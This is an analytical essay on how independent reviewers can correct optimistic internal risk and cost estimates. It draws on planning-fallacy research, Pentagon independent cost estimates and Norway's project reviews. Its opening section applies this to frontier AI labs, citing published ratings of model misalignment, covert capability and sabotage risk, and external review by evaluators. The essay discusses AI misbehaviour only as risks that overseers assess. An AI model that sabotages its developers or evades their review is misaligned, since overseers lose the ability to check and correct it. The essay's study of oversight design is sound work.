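# Independent challenge of internal AI risk assessments: what organizational designs work, and what frontier AI labs would need

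## Why do internal risk judgments run optimistic, and what counts as independent challenge?

An organization that wants to carry out a project usually also estimates its cost, duration and risks, and these estimates tend to be too favorable. This happens with railways, weapons programs and student theses. Governments have spent decades trying to correct it with separate estimating offices, compulsory checks and outside reviewers. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now face the same problem because they judge for themselves how dangerous their models are.

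An internal risk assessment is a developer's own written judgment of how likely its system is to cause serious harm and why that risk is acceptable. Independent challenge is scrutiny of that judgment by people who do not answer to those who made it and do not gain from its conclusion. Both conditions have to hold. A colleague from another team may be a sharp critic but works for the same executives, and an outside consultant stands to gain if their next contract depends on the answer.

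### What a lab writes, and who decides

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other employees comment on gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will build or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

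An internal risk assessment is an argument made of graded claims. The section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic gives its headline ratings in words. In a separate report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, it put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

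When a company rates its own model's risk as low, it gives itself permission to continue. Early versions of Anthropic's policy made this explicit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do, but its own findings still largely determine whether outsiders must review them. Anthropic must submit its Risk Report to an external reviewer if it concludes that a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits information that an outside researcher would need. A model meets that threshold if it can either replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic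 concludes that the model does not meet it, external review is optional unless the trust asks for it.

The verdict also involves judgment. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

None of this proves the ratings wrong. Anthropic published its first report of this kind (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an outside review, as practice for obligations that had not yet come into force. The August 2026 report included unwelcome news besides the higher rating. It disclosed that bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of contractor use (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The incentive is a reason to check a rating, but it doesn't show what the right rating is.

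### Four sources of optimism

Optimistic judgments come about in at least four ways, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to underestimate cost, time or risk in one's own plans. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honors theses and asked when they would hand them in. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. The latter average understates the delay because it leaves out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had predicted. They also gave a date assuming everything went as poorly as possible, and fewer than half had finished even by then. The students had little apparent reason to mislead the interviewer, which suggests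 their optimism was sincere.

In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students predict when they would finish a computer assignment. Students in the control group finished an average of 1.3 days later than they had predicted. For students who first recalled how earlier assignments had gone, the average delay was 1.0 day. It fell to 0.1 day only for students who also had to connect that history to the new assignment. Their individual errors were as large as the other students', but ran in both directions. So a record of similar cases can correct a sincere bias, provided the estimator has to use it. Reference class forecasting applies the same idea by predicting a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects. A lab has no record of AI catastrophes to consult, but it does have its own earlier risk judgments and the incidents that surprised it.

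Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate understatement of cost or risk to win approval. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion with the estimates made at the decision to build, in fixed prices. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects, and by 28 percent on average (45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads). Estimates had not improved in 70 years. They infer deceit, reasoning that honest errors would fall both above and below the actual cost, and that forecasters who were honest but optimistic would have learned from their mistakes.

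The step about learning seems weaker to me than it does to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, because Buehler found that students who finished late blamed one-off causes. A forecaster who does the same can stay sincerely optimistic through repeated failures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they have not given final proof of lying, which would take interviews with a large number of forecasters. Their data are much stronger evidence of bias in the estimates than of the motive behind it. Where the motive is deceit, a database of past projects will not help, because the promoter already knows the likely cost. Deterring deceit takes a checker who has nothing to gain and can see the underlying figures. It also takes penalties, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest could be financial, professional or even criminal when errors are consistent or foreseeable.

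Selecting the best-looking estimate produces optimism even when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten projects will each cost 100, and ten honest teams estimate them with random errors (a standard deviation of 20). A funder who picks the cheapest-looking project will on average pick an estimate of about 69, and the project will then overrun by some 45 percent. US cities compete in this way for discretionary federal transit grants. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat the competition as an incentive to shade the numbers, but it would also select honest underestimates. Most US highway money is distributed by formula rather than competition, so the smaller overruns on roads are consistent with both explanations. Hiring better or more honest estimators does little to correct the selection effect. It helps to mark up the winning estimate or make a new one after the choice. A lab that tries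 several safety arguments and goes forward with the one that looks strongest is making the same kind of selection.

Another cause is pressure against dissent, which keeps a sound estimate inside the organization from reaching the people who decide. In interviews that Flyvbjerg and colleagues draw on, planners, engineers and economists in US transit told the researcher Martin Wachs that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for a local elected official who wanted it started. Wachs's sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Misrepresentation and pressure against dissent occur together in his cases, because the official wants a false number and the planner, who knows better, goes along with it.

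The remedy for the planner's problem is protection, and Anthropic's policy offers some. Staff can report anonymously and to more than one recipient, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report. But the reporting channel covers breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the risk is higher than reported has to rely mainly on the round of internal comments, which go to the chief executive and later to the board.

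All four sources look alike from outside because each produces a number that is too favorable. A design that guards against only one of them may therefore miss the actual cause.

### Review and independent estimate

In an external review, outsiders check the developer's own argument and evidence. For an independent estimate, they form a second judgment from the data without starting from the developer's answer. If a project's cost has been estimated at 100, for example, a reviewer checks whether each step of that estimate holds, while an independent estimator works from the drawings and price records without looking at the first figure and may arrive at 140.

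A reviewer who starts from the developer's analysis can easily overlook a threat that the developer never considered. Reading a plan may also bias the reader towards it. Buehler and colleagues had 123 other students predict when participants in the assignment experiment would finish. Observers who read a participant's thoughts and plans predicted 8.0 days, while those who saw the participant's past record instead predicted 8.8. The difference is small and statistically weak, so it is at most suggestive.

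METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has drawn this distinction about its own work. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report, it said it was criticizing the developer's case, and that building its own case for risk or safety would be a different exercise. In November 2026 it published one of each on the same day. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the critique, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own judgment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

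An embedded assessment is done by outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team such access. An outsider's level of access does not determine their method, since an embedded outsider may still only review, and an estimator may work from public data alone.

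Reviews can also assess only the developer's argument. METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, but that finding leaves open how large the risk is. An independent estimator has to estimate the risk itself. Its estimate may be less accurate than the developer's, and it takes more time and requires more access to produce, but anyone can later compare both estimates with what happened.

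### How designs differ

Seven features separate one arrangement from another:

- The reporting line, or whom the challenger answers to. The 2025 report by Bowman and colleagues came with an internal review by two named reviewers and an outside one by METR. Only the outside one could count as independent challenge.
- Who selects the challenger and who pays. Anthropic picks its external reviewers with the trust's approval, and its policy excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and tokens (use of their models).
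- Access to information. This can range from the developer's finished text to nearly everything an employee sees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report.
- Whether the challenger makes an estimate or only reviews one. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
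- Weight in the decision. A challenger's view may be mere advice, may oblige the decision-makers to answer in writing, or may amount to a veto. Under Anthropic's policy the external reviewer can receive the report after the executives have approved it.
- Publication. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and redacted nothing. In the November assessment it left METR free to share its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.
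- Later scoring, meaning whether anyone compares the judgments with outcomes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could do so because railways get finished and the invoices add up. AI companies, writes the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify.

### Misses and false alarms

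A challenger can fail by approving a judgment that was too optimistic (a miss) or by objecting to one that was sound (a false alarm).

| | Challenger passes the judgment | Challenger objects |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment was too optimistic | Miss | Justified objection |
| The judgment was sound | Justified pass | False alarm |

If reviewers are judged only on the problems they miss, one who always objects will look perfect. An experiment by Buehler and colleagues illustrates the tradeoff between missed problems and false alarms. Student observers predicted that participants would take 8.5 days on average to finish their work, while the participants predicted 5.5. The work took 6.8. Between 66 and 71 percent of participants finished by the observers' dates, depending on what the observers had read, against 29 percent by their own. But the observers were too pessimistic by 1.7 days on average,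 where the participants were too optimistic by 1.3, and the observers were no more accurate. Their typical error was 2.7 days against the participants' 1.8, a difference that could be chance.

With a dangerous technology, it may be worth accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers, since a missed danger can kill people and a false alarm may only cause months of delay. But executives will probably stop listening to a challenger whose objections keep proving unfounded.

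Filling in the table requires outcomes, and there are few for catastrophic risks. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 and the lab estimates 1 in 1,000, there is still a 99% chance that no disaster happens and the optimistic estimate looks sound. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can be measured only over many judgments, and only if someone wrote the probabilities down.

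## Have the Pentagon's independent cost estimates corrected optimistic ones?

The US Department of Defense has had a separate group to estimate the cost of its weapons since 1972. Researchers have checked only one sample of finished programs for how often the group missed an optimistic estimate and how often it raised a false alarm. In that sample, when the group's estimate was well above the military's, the military's usually did prove too low. But officials seldom budgeted for the group's higher estimate, and other reforms of the same years may account for much of the later fall in cost overruns.

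### From reviewer to estimator

An independent cost estimate (ICE) comes from an office outside the military service that runs the program. The service also submits its own estimate, called the service cost position. It has a reason to keep that estimate low because it wants the program and competes with the other services for money.

The first independent cost estimates came from the Cost Analysis Improvement Group, which the Pentagon set up in 1972. *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005) describes the group's early work as closer to external review. Its analysts mostly took an estimate from the military service's headquarters and replaced the parts they objected to. Sometimes they gave only an opinion on how risky the estimate was.

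In 1983 Congress required an independent cost estimate for major programs. The group took sole responsibility for producing these estimates in 1992 and had the staff to do so about two years later. Around that time, the services also had to start describing each proposed program in enough detail for an outsider to estimate its cost. The group got more time for each estimate and better access to program offices and contractors.

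The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 moved the group's staff into a new Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). The president appoints its director, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Under the U.S. Code, the director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval* bars officials from approving a major program's engineering development or production until CAPE has conducted or approved an ICE of its full life-cycle cost. Until December 2024, the law also required an ICE at an earlier milestone. CAPE is entitled to any department records its director considers necessary, including classified and proprietary ones.

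CAPE's reporting line and access are about as strong as an internal challenger can have. It has much less influence over the decision, because the deciding official must consider the ICE but need not adopt it. CAPE may also approve an estimate made by someone else, in which case it is again a reviewer.

The deciding official may not be neutral either. For programs that reached their first milestone after October 2016, Congress gave the decision to the acquisition chief of the military department that manages the program, according to an appendix to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023), a report to Congress. So an estimate meant to restrain a service now often goes to an executive of that service.

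### How an ICE is built and where it goes

The estimators start from the service's description of what it wants to buy, then price the program's elements using what similar items have cost. CAPE's database holds cost reports on about 850 weapon programs, collected directly from contractors' business systems.

A single assumption can greatly change the total. Unit costs usually fall as a factory gains experience, and a learning curve assumes that each time output doubles, the unit cost falls to a fixed percentage of its previous level, called the slope. At a slope of 85 percent, the second unit costs 85 percent as much as the first, the fourth 72 percent and the hundredth 34 percent. At a slope of 90 percent, the hundredth costs 50 percent as much as the first. A service that assumes an 85 percent slope will therefore budget about a third less for the hundredth unit than an estimator whose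 records support 90 percent.

In late 2025, Michael Payne, CAPE's acting director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that CAPE and the services differ most often over how mature the technology is, how efficient production will be, how long the work will take and how to apply past costs (*Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*).

The estimators have to accept much of what they are told. McNicol and colleagues point out that estimators are generally not equipped to check a program's engineering or judge whether a contractor can do the work. If the service says a new engine will be ready in four years, the ICE may well assume the same.

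In the 1980s and 1990s, the estimate reached the deciding official through the Defense Acquisition Board, which reviewed major programs before each new phase. The board's rules were largely unwritten. The service's figure was the default budget, and the board discussed cost only if someone with standing raised it. As a rule of thumb, that happened when the ICE for a major part of the cost was more than 10 percent above the service's figure. The board then discussed the few elements that made up most of the difference, such as the slope of a learning curve or the provision for spare parts. If the cost group persuaded the official on one of these, the service might have to budget for the group's number on that element, but the rest of the service's estimate stood.

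These rules put the burden of proof on the challenger. They also saved the official time, because a dispute over two or three assumptions is easier to settle than one over the total.

### Twenty-five programs

McNicol and colleagues wrote their study at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. The Pentagon had used ICEs for more than thirty years by then, but the researchers knew of no earlier study that had directly assessed how accurate the estimates were.

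They began with 63 major programs that entered engineering development between 1985 and 1998. For 15 of these they could find no report by the cost group, and for 18 they had only one of the two estimates. They dropped another five, each for a different reason. That left 25, including the F-22 fighter, the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft and the Virginia-class submarine. Seventeen of the 25 date from 1994 or later, when the group was responsible for making the ICEs itself, so the results provide little evidence about its first two decades.

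None of the decision memoranda that the researchers obtained recorded which estimate the official had used for the procurement budget. In two cases, the researchers had to rely on the memories of the cost group's staff.

McNicol and colleagues rated an estimate acceptable if the actual procurement cost came within 25 percent of it. They adjusted costs for inflation, the number of units and, as far as the data allowed, later additions to the program. The upper limit comes from the 1982 Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a weapon's unit cost rises more than 15 percent above the approved baseline. If the increase exceeds 25 percent, the Pentagon must also certify that the program is essential to national security and that the new estimate is reasonable, or it cannot commit money to the program's major contracts. The lower limit has no such basis, and they call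 it arbitrary. A margin of 25 percent either way is generous, but the estimators were pricing production that would start several years later and run for ten years or more.

In 17 programs, the independent cost estimate (ICE) was within 10 percent of the service's estimate, so the board probably never discussed cost. McNicol and colleagues rated 14 of those service estimates acceptable, two too low and one too high. In the other eight programs, the ICE was more than 10 percent higher. The service's estimate proved too low in six of these, and the ICE was a false alarm in the other two.

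| | ICE within 10 percent of the service's figure | ICE more than 10 percent higher |
|---|---|---|
| Service's figure too low | 2 (misses) | 6 (justified objections) |
| Service's figure acceptable or too high | 15 | 2 (false alarms) |

By this count, the ICEs flagged six of the eight service estimates that were too low, and wrongly flagged two of the 17 that were not. Much of this apparently good record depends on how the researchers scored doubtful cases.

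Of the 17 programs on which the two estimates agreed, ten stayed within 25 percent and six overran by more than that. McNicol and colleagues did not blame the estimates for four of the six overruns, because earlier IDA research suggested that something else, such as a badly flawed contract, was a major cause. They had no time to examine those cases in detail. If low estimates were to blame in all four, the independent cost estimates caught six of 12 low estimates.

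Four of the six successful objections are also uncertain, because the researchers could not calculate the relevant cost growth. Two of these programs used unprecedented contracts. The Pentagon cancelled another during development and restructured the fourth after it was not approved at the first attempt. McNicol and colleagues credited the ICE in each case because it had pointed to a major flaw in the service's figure and later evidence largely supported it. That seems fair, but they applied a different standard to the rest. If those four programs are left out and the excuses are disallowed, the ICEs succeeded in two of eight cases.

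Valid excuses, such as bad management that estimators couldn't be expected to foresee, should count when judging their skill, but they are less useful to an official who wants to know whether a budget will hold. McNicol and colleagues also had cost growth data for 138 programs approved between fiscal 1970 and 1997. Of these, 66 percent stayed within 25 percent of their baseline, compared with 59 percent of the 17 programs where the ICE supported the service. The difference means nothing with so few cases, but there is no sign that an ICE's agreement made a budget any safer.

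An objection from the group was better evidence. In the two successful objections that the researchers could score by the rules, the final cost exceeded the independent cost estimate by more than 25 percent, so the independent estimators had also been optimistic, though less than the service.

Officials rarely adopted the independent cost estimates (ICEs) in full. Of the eight programs with a large gap between the service's estimate and the ICE, five went ahead on the service's figure alone, and another did so after a restructuring that was largely a response to the ICE. One went ahead on a blend of the two estimates. Only one of the 25 programs got a procurement budget based entirely on the ICE.

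The services argued that funding a program at the higher estimate would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its managers and contractors would find ways to spend the extra money. McNicol and colleagues looked for two signs of this in the one program that got the full amount: the Pentagon taking money back without cutting anything from the program, or the service adding features without asking for more money. They found neither. The ICE for that program was nearly double the service's estimate, and the program still overran the ICE by 20 to 25 percent, which put the final cost at roughly 2.4 times the service's estimate. One case cannot settle the argument, but this program's higher budget was clearly not padding.

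McNicol had a stake in the subject. From 1988 to 2002 he was a deputy director of the Pentagon office that housed the cost group, and the Pentagon commissioned the study. But the paper acknowledges its limits and calls its results "indicative, not definitive".

### CAPE's figures since 2009

The 2005 study came before CAPE, and CAPE's own figures look far better. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported in January 2023 that median cost growth was 27 percent for major programs approved in the ten years before the 2009 act and 3 percent for those approved in the ten years after it. Nunn-McCurdy breaches, the overruns the Pentagon must report to Congress under the 1982 law, fell from an average of 6.25 a year to 2.27. The median gap between the ICE and the service's estimate shrank from 6.9 to 2.1 percent.

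CAPE produced these favorable estimates of its own work and had an interest in them. The House Armed Services Committee had asked what return the Pentagon got from the office, and the same report argues that CAPE needs more staff.

The newer programs also had less time for their costs to grow. They were roughly three to 13 years past approval when the report came out, while the older group had had ten more years. *Have Changes in Acquisition Policy Influenced Cost Growth* (McNicol 2018) reports that the major programs of the 1960s and 1970s lasted 13 to 15 years on average. It counts only completed programs, because some costs may not show up fully until the end. Many of CAPE's newer programs were probably still far from finished. Lack of time must explain part of the drop from 27 to 3 percent, but we can't tell how much from two medians.

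Another problem is that cost growth and breaches both measure a program against its approved budget, so a higher budget improves both figures even if the weapon costs the same. The higher budget may simply be more realistic, which is what an ICE is for. The two signs that McNicol and colleagues looked for, money taken back and features added for free, would help distinguish a realistic budget from a padded one.

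Some evidence supports CAPE. McNicol cites a 2016 report by the Pentagon's acquisition chief, which found that development costs had grown less than one would expect when budgets are tight. This is again the Pentagon's own account, but it covers roughly 2010 to 2016 and allows for tight budgets, which usually make overruns worse. Some of the improvement after 2009 is probably real, but a fall of 24 percentage points likely exaggerates it.

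The narrowing gap between the two estimates is harder to interpret. The Office of the Secretary of Defense treats it as a sign of quality and says that converging estimates led to fewer breaches. Payne told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the median gap was now about 2.0 percent. He said the Pentagon had been collecting more data from contractors on actual costs, which had made everyone's estimates more realistic. If so, a small gap is a sign of success, because the services have learned what CAPE will accept and correct their figures in advance. McNicol and colleagues had already seen this in the 1990s, when some of the cost group's best work led to early changes in the service's own estimate.

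But the gap would also shrink if CAPE challenged the services less. Payne wrote that his office copes with its workload partly by delegating estimates to the services. An estimate that a service makes and CAPE approves will be close to what the service thinks. The two sides also draw on the same database, so they could agree on the cost of a weapon unlike anything in it and both be wrong.

Comparing both estimates with the final cost, as IDA did, could separate these explanations. The services' estimates should have moved closer to the final cost if the services have improved, and CAPE's should have moved further from it if CAPE has softened. The median gap alone cannot distinguish the two, and it can also hide a few very large disputes, which Payne says still occur.

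### The Packard reforms

McNicol's data run from 1965 to 2009, stopping just as CAPE begins, but they cover the start of independent costing and four decades of changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons. He measures growth in unit cost from approval to the end of production. Unit cost is the sum of development and procurement costs divided by the number of units.

Costs grew by 74 percent on average for programs approved from fiscal 1965 to 1969, under defense secretaries McNamara and Clifford. The average was 37 percent for programs approved in the decade after July 1969, when deputy secretary David Packard introduced a set of reforms. McNicol checked for other differences between the two groups. Budgets were tight in both periods, but the later programs ran longer, and 42 of 49 continued into years of generous funding, when the military services tend to add features, compared with four of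 the 16 earlier programs. Both differences should have raised the later average.

After 1970, successive procurement regimes made no statistically significant difference once McNicol allowed for how tight funding was. When he left the regimes out of the model, he found a small downward trend of about 0.4 percentage points a year. He concludes that Packard's reforms worked and kept working because nobody undid them.

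Independent costing was one part of the change, but McNicol gives most of the credit to two other measures. Packard banned total package procurement, in which a contractor promised fixed prices for development, production and often some maintenance before doing the full-scale engineering. He also introduced a separate phase for developing the technology, under the motto "fly-before-you-buy", so that programs asking for full development would carry less risk.

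The evidence against total package contracts is strong. Ten programs in McNicol's data used these contracts, and their unit costs grew by 86 percent on average. Only one of the ten had cost growth below 50 percent. Companies competed for these contracts, so the process may also have selected the bids that happened to be most optimistic.

Even so, the ban cannot easily explain the whole improvement. Only four programs of the McNamara and Clifford years used such a contract. If costs on those four grew by the average for programs with that type of contract, costs on the other 12 still grew by about 70 percent. That leaves a large drop to be explained by some combination of the technology phase, the new reviews and the independent estimates.

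One way to isolate the effect of the independent estimates is to compare programs approved before and after the cost group could influence them. Packard's reforms began in 1969, but fiscal 1974 was the first full year of approvals the group could affect. McNicol and colleagues report that procurement costs, the only costs their figures cover, grew by an average of 30 percent for programs approved in fiscal 1970 to 1973 and 16 percent for those approved in the following decade. The share of programs that overran by 30 percent or more fell from 40 to 20 percent.

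A few unusual programs could account for this difference, which at first sight is the best evidence that independent costing lowered overruns. The early group had only 15 programs, and McNicol's later paper mentions three from the early 1970s that still had total package contracts, probably because they had started under the old rules. If all three were among the 15 and grew by 86 percent, the other 12 averaged 16 percent, the same as in the following decade. This calculation is rough because it mixes two measures of growth, and it may overstate the effect. The comparison also cannot separate the influence of the estimate from that of the meeting at which someone had to defend a budget, as McNicol and colleagues note.

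The review process as a whole seems to do some good. In the late 1980s Congress let the Pentagon exempt a group of programs from many of its own acquisition regulations. Their unit costs grew by 49 percent on average, compared with 20 percent for all the programs of that period in McNicol's data. He warns against making too much of this because he had not traced which relaxed rules affected costs, or how.

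### When money is tight

The regimes after 1970 may have differed little, but budgets mattered a great deal. In the first of the two funding cycles that McNicol studied, costs grew about twice as much for programs approved in lean years as for those approved in good years. In the second cycle, which began with the cuts after the Cold War, they grew nearly ten times as much. Costs rose by at least half in 40 of the 110 completed programs from lean years, compared with four of the 46 from good years.

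Part of the reason is that competition for funds is fiercer in lean years, so a service has more to gain from a low estimate. The rules did not allow riskier programs in those years, so McNicol asks why the review process failed to stop them. Independent estimators were at work for most of that time and did not prevent the problem, which counts against the design as the Pentagon ran it. The design looks least effective in lean years, when the services have the most reason to understate costs.

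McNicol considers several explanations. More problems per program may have overloaded the reviewers. The services may have fought harder against any change that would take more time or money. They may also have proposed modest programs and improved them later, although such changes account for less than a third of the cost growth. Senior officials may also have known the risks and accepted them. When a country can't afford the forces it expects to have, an official can cancel a program, delay it or believe a low estimate, and believing the estimate is the least painful at the time.

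If officials knowingly accepted the risk, better estimates would not have helped. There is at least one such episode. In the 1990s the Pentagon experimented with contracts, mostly for satellites, that gave companies wide freedom over how to meet a performance target. It expected large savings and wrote them into the approved budgets, apparently over the objections of the independent cost analysts in at least some cases. Nothing obliged anyone to act on the analysts' findings. The savings never came. Of the six programs that McNicol lists, five had high cost growth and the sixth was cancelled. The Pentagon dropped the approach in 2002.

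### More work and fewer people

The 2009 act gave CAPE more to do, and the fiscal 2011 budget planned for it to grow to 210 civilian staff, but it never reached that number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense lists 150 authorized civilian posts in fiscal 2011 and 120 in 2020, slightly fewer than before the act. CAPE lost staff through a series of across-the-board savings, including a 10 percent cut to the Secretary's office and later a 20 percent one, rather than through a decision to weaken independent costing.

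Meanwhile, the number of studies that Congress ordered from CAPE rose almost fivefold over about ten years. The average analyst reviewed about $19 billion of planned spending in 2011 and more than $30 billion a decade later. These figures cover the whole office, which also advises on strategy and budgets, so the cost estimators' workload may have grown faster or slower. Funding for their database was also cut, which the report acknowledges "put the quality of cost estimates at risk".

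CAPE's staff shortage and outdated tools are hard to reconcile with the claim that cost growth had nearly vanished, since the improvement supposedly happened in the same years. The better data and the services' own analysts may have made up for the losses, or the damage may take years to appear, since a poor estimate from 2018 would show up as an overrun only in the 2020s. Either way, the report cannot easily claim both that CAPE's size matters and that its results prove its worth.

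CAPE did regain some staff, and the report projected 164 civilians by 2023. Congress then added to its duties again, requiring it to estimate the cost of large military construction projects and review what weapons cost to keep running. In 2025, Payne described his cost staff as "stretched" but able to meet the legal requirements by passing more work to the services. He also saw a shortfall in the Pentagon's ability to check an estimate's main assumptions as fast as today's programs move. The defense act for fiscal 2026 now focuses the acquisition system on equipping forces quickly and cost-effectively, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*.

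The U.S. Code's *Independent Cost Estimation and Cost Analysis* requires the Secretary of Defense to give CAPE "sufficient professional staff", but the passage sets no number, and the Secretary runs the department whose programs CAPE examines. In 2023 Congress also ordered the Secretary to set up, by June 2024, a small team independent of CAPE to challenge the assumptions behind CAPE's main strategic and operational analyses. The Senate Armed Services Committee noted that, as of September 2025, Congress had received no notice that the team existed.

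The Pentagon's independent testing office shows how quickly such a body can shrink. Congress created it in 1983 to judge whether weapons work, and its position in the department is similar to CAPE's. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended the office's contractor support within seven days. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route that skips many of the usual steps. The office's staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

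The cuts also affected outside researchers. IDA, which produced the 2005 accuracy study, lost all its work for the testing office, and its president told employees that it could not maintain its current staffing level, CBS News reported.

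## Have compulsory outside checks made public works budgets more accurate?

Pentagon officials could receive an independent estimate and still budget for the military service's lower one. Norway and Britain, by contrast, require an outside correction to public works budgets. Norway's large state projects must pass a check by outside consultants before parliament votes on them. British transport planners must add a percentage to their estimates, based on how far similar projects have overrun. Overruns fell in both countries, but larger budgets explain much of the fall, and there is little sign that the estimates became more precise.

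### Two reviews before parliament votes

Several Norwegian public projects of the 1980s and 1990s went far over budget. A government working group looked at 11 projects and found overruns in eight. *The Norwegian state project model*, by Hanssen (2025) of the finance ministry, lists the main problems as scope creep (gradual additions to a project) and the rising cost of planning and contracts. In 2000 the ministry made outside review compulsory for state projects estimated at NOK 500 million (about €60 million) or more. The threshold is now NOK 1 billion, or NOK 300 million for digital projects. The rule exempts the oil and gas sector and state-owned companies that handle their own investments.

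The review that began in 2000, now called QA2, takes place when an agency has finished planning a project and needs parliament to approve the money. In 2005 the government added an earlier review, QA1, which takes place before the Cabinet chooses a concept, such as a bridge, tunnel or ferry to cross a fjord. For QA1, the agency describes the problem and compares alternatives. The consultants check whether those alternatives fit the need, then do their own cost-benefit analysis and rank the options.

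For QA2, the consultants receive the management plan, a complete cost estimate, at least two contract strategies and a record of what has changed since QA1. The review takes two to five months, according to *The quality assurance scheme* by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. If the agency has supplied too little information, the consultants stop until it supplies more.

The finance ministry selects the consultants by competition and currently has agreements with seven groups of firms. The ministry responsible for the project orders the review from one of these groups, in cooperation with the finance ministry. Firms that have already worked on a project cannot review it, as Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) explain in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*.

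QA2 is partly an external review and partly an independent estimate. The consultants quantify the uncertainty themselves and propose their own figures, but they start from the agency's documents, so they may miss whatever the agency missed.

### From a probability to a budget

Both the agency and the consultants estimate a range of possible costs. They start with a base estimate of the listed items and add the extras that such projects usually turn out to need, which gives the expected cost. They then judge how likely each uncertainty is and how much it could add or save. They combine these judgments into a curve showing, for any sum, the probability that the project will cost no more than that. The P50 is the sum with a 50 percent chance of being enough, and the P85 is the sum with an 85 percent chance.

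Suppose the estimated cost of a road is normally distributed, with a mean of NOK 1,000 million and a standard deviation of 150 million. The P50 is then 1,000 million and the P85 about 1,155 million. The planners also draw up a reduction list of features they could drop if money ran short, here worth 30 million. Parliament would normally approve the P85 minus the reduction list, or about 1,125 million. The agency building the road gets a budget of about the P50 and needs its ministry's consent to spend more.

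This arrangement addresses the US military services' objection to higher budgets, because in Norway the people who build the project do not control the reserve. Parliament can ignore the consultants and set another figure.

### Fewer overruns and larger reserves

*Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) covers 96 projects that went through Norway's scheme. About a quarter went over budget, compared with 86 percent in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample. But Norwegian budgets are deliberately set above the likely cost, so most projects should finish under budget even if estimating has not improved.

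The record is compatible with either sound or mildly optimistic estimates. If every budget were a true P85, about 14 of the 96 projects would overrun, and the chance of 24 or more overruns would be under 1 percent. That alone would suggest that the consultants and agencies were still somewhat optimistic. But the reduction list lowers the budget. In the example above, 1,125 million has only an 80 percent chance of being enough unless the agency drops something. If every budget had an 80 percent chance of being enough, about 19 projects would overrun, and the chance of 24 or more overruns would be about one in seven. Projects built in the same years also face the same price rises, which makes a cluster of overruns more likely than calculated here.

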